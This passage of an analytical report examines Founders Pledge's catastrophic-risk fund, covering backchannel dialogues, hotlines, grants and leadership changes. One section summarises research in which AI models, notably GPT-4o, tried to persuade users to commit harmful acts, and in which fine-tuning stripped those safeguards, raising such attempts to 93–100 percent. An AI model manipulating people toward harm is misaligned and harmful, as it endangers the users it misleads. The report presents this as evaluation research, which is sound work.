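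The talks can also do some of the diplomats' work, which Ruhl calls a "diplomatic subsidy". Experts have time to work through technical problems, and they can make proposals that officials would be embarrassed to have rejected. Some participants may later take government jobs and bring their knowledge with them.

Ruhl thinks the strongest argument for Track II talks is that they can put a neglected danger on the agenda of several governments at once. American donors cannot easily pay for policy advocacy in China, but Chinese participants in these talks often have close ties to the state and can raise concerns with it. Ruhl draws on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who found that Western scientists had influenced Soviet policy partly because power was so centralized that an idea could prevail over military opposition if the general secretary accepted it. Ruhl is cautious about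 applying this to China, which has a similar party structure but differs in many other ways.

A session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. Organizers and participants told Ruhl that people speak most openly over meals and drinks, so he argues that good hotels and business-class flights may be worth paying for. He may be right, but the people who told him this benefit from that spending. He also advises donors to choose grave topics, organizers who can attract well-connected people, and projects with a plan for getting ideas to officials. He recommends against funding talks with no link to policymaking.

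### Whether talks change what states do

The best historical evidence comes from the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. During negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell earthquakes from secret tests, and the Soviets objected. Scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed seismic detectors instead. President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission both credited the proposal with a breakthrough. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not use the detectors, so the talks seem to have helped by restarting stalled negotiations.

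In a more recent case, in 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently feared an imminent American attack in the South China Sea. A former Pentagon policymaker told Ruhl that Chinese officials raised the alarm through unofficial dialogues and that the warning reached the Pentagon's leaders, who called their Chinese counterparts to say no attack was coming. The claim that the dialogues played a role rests on this single anonymous interview, and the reassurance went through an official telephone link.

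The statistical evidence is less useful. One study of conflict mediation found that combining official and unofficial talks was 1.2 times as effective as official talks alone. Ruhl considers this weak evidence because unofficial talks may be more common where a settlement is already likely. He also does not rely on the psychological finding that contact between groups reduces prejudice. The average correlation is about −0.2, which would explain less than 5 percent of the variation in prejudice, and rival governments have real conflicts of interest as well as prejudices.

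Some talks achieve little. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013) reviews Track II diplomacy in the Middle East. It treats Iran and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as cases where such diplomacy could support official negotiations, but classes Syria, Bahrain and Lebanon as "limited influence cases". Talks can also do damage if participants pass on false claims about a rival's weapons or undercut official negotiators. Ruhl suggests that organizers keep their governments informed, question participants after each meeting and ask for evidence of any surprising claim.

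### The case for and against hotlines

Hotlines are meant to do something similar when the danger is greatest. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up the first one, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their leaders exchanged messages. The agreement was their first bilateral arms control agreement, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*.

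Founders Pledge's *Call Me, Maybe?* examines whether such links work. All the hotline messages from the Six-Day War of 1967 are now public, and Founders Pledge classed 85.7 percent as crisis management, 4.8 percent as threats and the rest as mixed or unclear, which is consistent with 18, one and two messages out of 21. The messages show that leaders used the line mostly to calm the crisis, but not that the crisis would have been worse without it. In 1984 the Soviet Union reportedly used the hotline to warn the United States about a stray missile, which crashed in Finland, though little evidence about the incident survives.

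Hotlines have also failed several times. In 2001 an American spy plane made an emergency landing on China's Hainan Island after an encounter with Chinese fighters, and Chinese leaders did not answer repeated calls. The United States and the Soviet Union are not known to have used their hotline in 1983, when Soviet officials apparently mistook a NATO exercise for preparations to attack. India and Pakistan reportedly did not use theirs in 2022 after India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake.

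Founders Pledge concluded that donors should not pay for new hotlines, because the most dangerous pairs of rivals already have them. It was more interested in whether the existing ones would survive a war. Its illustration uses the same odds as the earlier example, in which all-out nuclear war kills two million people a year in expectation. If a sturdier hotline prevented one in a thousand of the escalations to all-out war, the expected benefit would be:

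0.001 × 2 million = 2,000 lives a year

But Founders Pledge says it does not know whether hotlines reduce escalation or increase it. Leaders might be more cautious when they fear losing contact, so a more reliable hotline could make them bolder. If so, the same calculation gives 2,000 deaths a year. The advice was therefore to study the question before building anything, through wargames in which only some teams have a working hotline, and through talks with Chinese experts about why their leaders do not answer calls.

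### The dialogue grants

The clearest case of rescue funding was for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu that ran the only US-China dialogue devoted to strategic nuclear issues. The dialogue lost its US government funding in 2019 and did not meet in person again until after September 2023, when outside donors gave $200,000 on the fund managers' advice. Reuters later reported that Chinese delegates had said China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Ruhl warns against taking such assurances at face value, but a government can compare them with information from other sources. In 2025 the fund itself gave the Pacific Forum $250,000 to start talks among American, Chinese and Russian experts on nuclear weapons, grand strategy and catastrophic risks.

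INHR, which organizes talks between American and Chinese experts, had earlier received €115,000 for a session on how AI might worsen biological risks. In 2025 it received $200,000 for further work on that subject and on advanced AI, including AI agents. The Institute for Security and Technology received $140,000 to plan US-China talks on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, framed to appeal to the Trump administration.

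The Brookings Institution already ran a US-China dialogue on AI. A $50,000 grant let it work with the Hoover Institution, a more conservative think tank, on roundtables and briefings for administration officials. The grant closely follows Ruhl's advice, since he had noticed a slight liberal bias in some dialogues and wanted them to survive changes of government.

The $250,000 grant to CNAS funded talks among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are partners rather than rivals. Their companies make much of the equipment and many of the chips that advanced AI requires, so any agreement on AI would need their support. The topics include biological and cyber risks, safety standards and export controls. China could see better coordination on export controls as an effort to contain it, so this grant fits the goal of easing great-power rivalry less well than the others.

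### The Conclave and the money for dialogue

By 2024 the fund's managers had found that the dialogues were poorly coordinated, a problem that adding more would not solve. Organizers knew little about one another's meetings, and several had invited the same leading Chinese AI experts to discuss similar topics while other subjects went uncovered. Policymakers complained that they had no overview of the dialogues. The managers worked with the US National Academy of Sciences to design the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, which received $429,000.

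According to Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks*, the Conclave was to meet twice a year in Washington. It would bring together the organizers of American dialogues with China, Russia and India, the donors who pay for them, and officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. They would compare what they had heard, within each dialogue's confidentiality rules, and plan future meetings. If several Chinese delegations expressed the same worry, officials would have more reason to believe it. The Conclave has since attracted other funders, which suggests that they also saw a need for it.

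Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to backchannel talks involving the United States, enough for three to forty sessions at the usual price. The lower figure looks too small for 2025, because the fund alone spent $680,000 on talks between rivals that year and describes itself as only one of the largest donors. The estimate also excludes governments, which pay for some dialogues, as the Pacific Forum's history shows.

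Even if the estimate is right, the case for more money depends on whether dialogues are short of funds or of Chinese experts. Another $200,000 can start a dialogue where funding is lacking, but if dialogues already compete for the same few experts, it may only add to the invitations those experts receive. The Conclave addresses that competition, so it may be worth more than another dialogue at the same price.

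### The ten direct grants of 2025

Founders Pledge reports ten grants from the fund in 2025, including one for the war-termination project and a contribution to Inter Mediate made through a group of nuclear funders.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin Center and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Research on ending a nuclear war |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | US-China-Russia talks on nuclear and other catastrophic risks |
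| CNAS | $250,000 | Talks on AI among experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | US-China talks on advanced AI and biological risk |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Government placement in AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US-China talks on advanced AI |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | AI in the training of arms control negotiators |
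| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Independent journalism on AI |
| Brookings and Hoover | $50,000 | Briefings based on US-China AI talks |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Backchannel talks on nuclear risk |

The six dialogue grants accounted for 55 percent of the money. Eight of the ten grants, worth $1.39 million and including the war-termination project, dealt wholly or partly with AI, a large shift from the fund's early work on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Negotiation Academy planned a research group, policy briefings and a 2026 conference in Reykjavik, because many arms control specialists knew little about recent progress in AI. The Tarbell Center's grant was to pay for about 14 stories and one journalist's salary for a year. Founders Pledge valued the center's editorial independence, which also means donors cannot know in advance what the journalists will conclude.

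### The fund's accounts and Ruhl's departure

Until 2025, the managers' influence came mainly from directing other people's money. The fund itself paid out $3.57 million through 2025, less than the $5.5 million in advised grants that IBBIS and the Carnegie Endowment received between them. The difference was especially large in 2023, when direct grants totaled $322,170 and advised grants totaled $5.51 million.

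Donors had given the fund $10.93 million by the end of 2025, about three quarters of it ($8.25 million) in that year. On December 3, 2025, the fund still held $7.46 million, enough to last almost four and a half years at the 2025 rate of spending. Founders Pledge explains that much of the money arrived late in the year and that it planned to spend most of it in the coming quarters. This is reasonable, but the fund promises to act quickly in a dangerous period, so holding such a balance for long would weaken its case for new donations.

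The figures for earlier years differ between sources. The 2025 accounts imply that the fund had received $2.67 million and granted $1.90 million by the end of 2024, while Founders Pledge's review of 2024 gives $5.1 million and $2.1 million. The review may include the first months of 2025 or count some contributions differently.

Ruhl left during 2025, joining Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) in June, according to Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl* page. The fund's report describes him as its co-lead "for 2025 & part of 2026", which implies a later departure, but his new employer is the better authority on when he started. He became an associate program officer on the biosecurity team led by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had reviewed the Founders Pledge guide to biological risks. The team has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's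 *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page. Its average grant, about $1.9 million, exceeds the Founders Pledge fund's total payouts in 2025. Much of the money the fund now had to spend probably arrived after Ruhl left.

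## AI evaluation, joint nuclear funding and new leadership, 2026

Libbie Prescott was the first to take over management of that money. She became lead of the Global Catastrophic Risks program, which runs the fund, in January 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*. She has a doctorate in molecular biology and previously worked as an American diplomat, taught at Georgetown University and directed a program at the US National Academies, which hosts the Conclave. She planned to continue working in the program's existing fields and to look for projects that philanthropists had not yet created.

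By late July, however, Founders Pledge named Matt Lerner, its head of research, as the program's lead and no longer listed Prescott on the team. It seems to have published no explanation, though donors who rely on the managers' judgement have reason to want one. Founders Pledge's staff page *Libbie Prescott* still listed her as the lead in November, but such pages go out of date, and in June 2026 Founders Pledge still described Ruhl as the lead a year after he had left. Lerner therefore probably runs the program now, which would make him its third leader in little more than a year.

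### Five grants on AI

In the first half of 2026 the program made five grants on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Sammy Martin, a researcher on the team, gives the reasons in Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Regulators had gained the authority to test these models but lacked the means to do it well, and governments could quickly dismantle the testing bodies they had built.

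| Recipient | Total | From the fund | From members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | $301,600 | – | Coordination among about 130 organizations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | A six-month task force on manipulation tests |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | $100,000 | – | Polling and communications in the UK |
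| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | $63,000 | – | A public dashboard of test results |
| All | $1,164,600 | $964,600 | $200,000 | |

Founders Pledge mentions members' donations only for FAR.AI and Apart Research, so the fund presumably paid for the other three alone. It says the fund directed over $1 million, but the total is that high only if it includes the members' $200,000. The fund's own list, in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, gives $295,960 for Future Matters and dates the grant to July. Future Matters is in Berlin, so the exchange rate may explain the difference in the amount.

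### What a manipulation test measures

The largest grant builds on the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a test that FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, had already developed. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which measures whether a model tries to persuade someone of something harmful, whether or not it succeeds. The paper defines an attempt as any text whose apparent goal is to shape, reinforce or change a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions.

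The test uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, the weakening of human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture and human trafficking. The researchers instruct one model to persuade a user that a statement is true. A second model plays the user and starts out disagreeing. The two exchange three rounds of messages, and a third model judges whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt to persuade. A separate check identifies refusals.

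The researchers tested a dozen models, and all of them argued for the harmless statements. On the plainly harmful ones, OpenAI's o3 and a few others almost always refused, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user in around 30 percent of cases, and GPT-4o tried in most. GPT-4o's safeguards evidently covered helping with harmful acts much better than persuading people to commit them. It had tried to persuade the user on 59 of 100 harmful topics, but it refused all 100 requests when the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts.

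Those safeguards were also easy to remove. When the researchers retrained GPT-4o through the service OpenAI offers its customers, the rate of attempts rose to between 93 and 100 percent in every category of harmful act.

Using a model as the judge is reliable enough to show that GPT-4o usually complied on harmful topics, but not to rank two models that are a few points apart. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and their majority verdict matched the judge's 84 percent of the time overall and 77 percent of the time on harmful topics. With five different judges, GPT-4o's attempt rate on those topics ranged from 56 to 65 percent. When Gemini played the user, the range was 57 to 74 percent.

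The test measures obedience, but Martin worries more that people will come to rely on more capable and autonomous systems, which might manipulate them without being told to. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that detecting such hidden manipulation needs other tests. They reasonably treat their own as a first check, because a model that will argue for mass murder on request has a serious weakness whatever else it might do.

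Founders Pledge also believes that the test changed Google's behaviour. It says Google responded to the findings by building its own manipulation tests and cutting Gemini's compliance on harmful topics by more than 50 percentage points. However, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found in February that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every harmful request, up from 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied less than 10 percent of the time. Any large improvement in Gemini must have come after that, or under different conditions.

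The results depend heavily on the test conditions. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on about 90 percent of harmful topics at its low reasoning setting and about 25 percent at its high one, a larger difference than the improvement Founders Pledge reports. Removing two sentences from the instructions, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, lowered the rate to 75 percent. A drop of 50 points means little unless both tests used the same instructions and settings.

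Google's own test, unlike FAR.AI's, measures changes in people's attitudes and behaviour. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, while others talk to a model without such instructions or use no AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the paper behind the test, builds on a 2024 classification of manipulation that predates FAR.AI's test.

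A model could do badly on one of these tests and well on the other, for example by agreeing to every request but convincing nobody. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of a change of belief had roughly doubled on average, though the sample was too small to tell whether this was chance.

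The EvalEval Coalition, which has about 400 members, has addressed part of this problem by designing a common format for recording test results and conditions. The grant pays for a dashboard where officials can compare the results. The format would reveal a difference in settings like the one that changed Gemini's score, but a test of willingness would still not measure effect. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, has already adopted the format, and at $63,000 this grant is the easiest of the five to defend.

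### The European deadline

FAR.AI and Apart Research were working for the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned, although the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand information, gain access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

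The Office probably needs outside help. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate, and a recommendation that it have at least 160 people doing this work by 2030.

Founders Pledge justified both grants by citing the August deadline, but the fund's list dates them to June, so the money arrived at most about two months before it. The Office can still use the tests after the deadline because its powers do not expire. Whether it has used them is not publicly known. It would be a good sign if the Office relied on one of the tests in a formal request to a company, or if official guidance adopted their methods.

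### Defending and coordinating institutions

The other two grants are more political. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants to protect the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release. Founders Pledge thinks political support for the institute has weakened, and argues that defending it now costs far less than rebuilding it later. The grant pays for opinion polls, a newsroom and coordinated messaging among organizations that favour AI safety. If the institute survives, it will be hard to tell whether the campaign saved it, because governments keep most institutions anyway.

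Future Matters runs groups through which about 130 organizations share information on AI and biosecurity policy. To show why these groups are needed, Martin cites the release of Claude Mythos, an AI model that can break into computer networks. Dozens of organizations worked out responses separately, duplicating one another's effort and sometimes contradicting one another in public. The argument for the Conclave is similar but concerns dialogues. Two international groups had already handed their coordination to Future Matters because their organizers could not sustain it, which suggests demand.

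But coordination works against the diversification that Ruhl had recommended to nuclear donors, a drawback that Founders Pledge does not discuss. Organizations that settle on one strategy stop contradicting one another, but they may also all make the same mistake. This danger is smaller if the groups mostly share information than if they mostly agree on a message.

### From dialogue to testing, and partly back

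None of the five grants pays for talks between rival states, the fund's main expense in 2025. The program still describes cooperation between great powers as a precondition for safely getting through the arrival of transformative technology. British opinion polls and European enforcement are only distantly related to that aim.

They fit better with another line of research at Founders Pledge. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for donors, grew out of the same kind of investigation as the guides to nuclear and biological risk. Tom Barnes had worked on AI policy inside the British government that year and became convinced that governments were unprepared. He favoured projects that would make society more resilient, strengthen governments' expertise, coordinate the major players or advance technical safety research. On this basis, Founders Pledge's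 *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* recommended four organizations, including FAR.AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. These two were among the five recipients in 2026, so the shift toward them began well before the change of leadership.

In October the fund returned to the risks of rivalry and nuclear war with three grants totaling $250,000, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*. It gave $100,000 to continue the Asilomar Dialogues on AI and nuclear weapons, which involve the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the UN's disarmament institute. Another $80,000 funds discussions with a Shanghai institute on how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear war, and a US-Russia exercise about a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon. The last $70,000 funds a study of whether middle powers and private companies could pool their tracking data in an independent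 center. If a satellite failed, a neutral account of the cause might keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack on its nuclear command system.

### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Founders Pledge has also tried to increase its influence on nuclear risk by working with larger funders. After MacArthur's exit, it joined Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens in a new consortium. The consortium planned to distribute its first $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025).

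The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and the members chose 12 projects worth $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, then joined them. Longview supported ten of the projects, Carnegie eight and PAX sapiens five. Founders Pledge supported one, run by Inter Mediate, a group that includes former diplomats and organizes backchannel talks. The work covers four pairs of rivals: the United States and China, India and Pakistan, India and China, and the United States and North Korea.

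The fund's $40,000 was less than 1 percent of the round. Carnegie provided almost $3 million, including $400,000 for Inter Mediate, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). Longview, PAX sapiens and other funders must have paid the remaining $2.4 million or so. Carnegie also gave $450,000, without a partner, to Search for Common Ground's simulation of escalation, so it could presumably have found the last $40,000 for Inter Mediate too.

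The consortium's members review applications together, but each chooses which projects to support and signs its own grant agreements. They have no shared pool of money like the fund's. The main advantage is that applicants can reach several donors with one proposal, and donors can see what the others are considering. Founders Pledge says the consortium pools money because most promising nuclear projects need more than one funder can provide, but the awards averaged about $453,000, and the fund had just given $400,000 by itself for research on ending a nuclear war.

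The round also left most of the demand for funding unmet. The winners received $5.4 million, about 8% of the more than $68 million requested in promising proposals, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Some of the rejected projects may have overlapped, and some may have proved less promising on closer study. Still, the fund's unspent balance was larger than the whole round, and it could have supported several more of these projects without searching for them.

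Meanwhile, other donors began funding work on escalation control. They gave $650,000 to New America for work on ways to halt escalation after a first nuclear strike, and $680,000 to the Atlantic Council for work that includes wargames on limited strikes. Together, these sums exceed all the funding Ruhl had found for such work over a decade. His argument may have helped persuade these donors, but the subject is now even less neglected.

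Much the same applies to space. Three of the 12 projects, worth almost $1.4 million, concern nuclear weapons or escalation in orbit, which was also the subject of the fund's $80,000 grant in October. That grant may still add something because it includes Chinese and Russian perspectives, but the topic no longer lacks donors.

A second call opened in April 2026, offering small grants of $50,000 to $200,000 and large ones of up to $1 million. The members say in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) that they do not usually favour meetings unless organizers specify how these will measurably change policy or coordination. Many unofficial dialogues could not meet that requirement. The members expected to announce decisions in late fall or winter. The fund's October grants match the call's subjects and fall within its range for small grants, but Founders Pledge does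 not link them to the call.

### Whether large funders leave gaps

Founders Pledge justifies a small fund by claiming that it can act where the largest donors are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely associated with particular groups. Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion for work on AI and biological catastrophe in 2026, roughly 600 times what the fund paid out in 2025. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, published by Coefficient Giving, says that the organization's AI governance team alone moved more than $140 million in 2025.

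Coefficient Giving does not seem to have avoided the fund's subjects for political reasons. It supports policy advocacy and has been recruiting a China specialist to help Chinese and Western experts cooperate on AI safety. The fund's 2026 AI grants also do not show that it is especially fast, since the European deadline was known long in advance.

A better argument for the fund starts with Coefficient Giving's statement that its main constraint is people, not money. It says that each of its grantmakers is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. A small grant can take nearly as much investigation as a large one, so someone with that workload has little time for a $63,000 dashboard. A small team that finds and checks such projects is therefore useful even when money is plentiful. But its contribution is mainly the work of its staff, which donors to the fund do not pay for.

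The case is weaker for established organizations that already attract other funders. *From Discovery to Deployment* reports that FAR.AI had won a European Commission contract to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that it also received money from the AI Safety Fund. This funding may not cover manipulation tests, and Founders Pledge says the groups doing this work needed money before August. But a group with such backers has a fair chance of finding another donor. If that chance was 60 percent, the $500,000 grant added only an expected $200,000 to FAR.AI's work and saved other funders an expected $300,000. The saving is worth little if those funders don't have enough staff to spend it.

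The claim of independence also needs qualification. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, helped pay Founders Pledge's running costs, and the two organizations work together on biosecurity. These ties do not mean that Coefficient Giving influences the fund's choices, but a recipient that needed to avoid any association with the largest funder would not fully avoid it by taking money from Founders Pledge.
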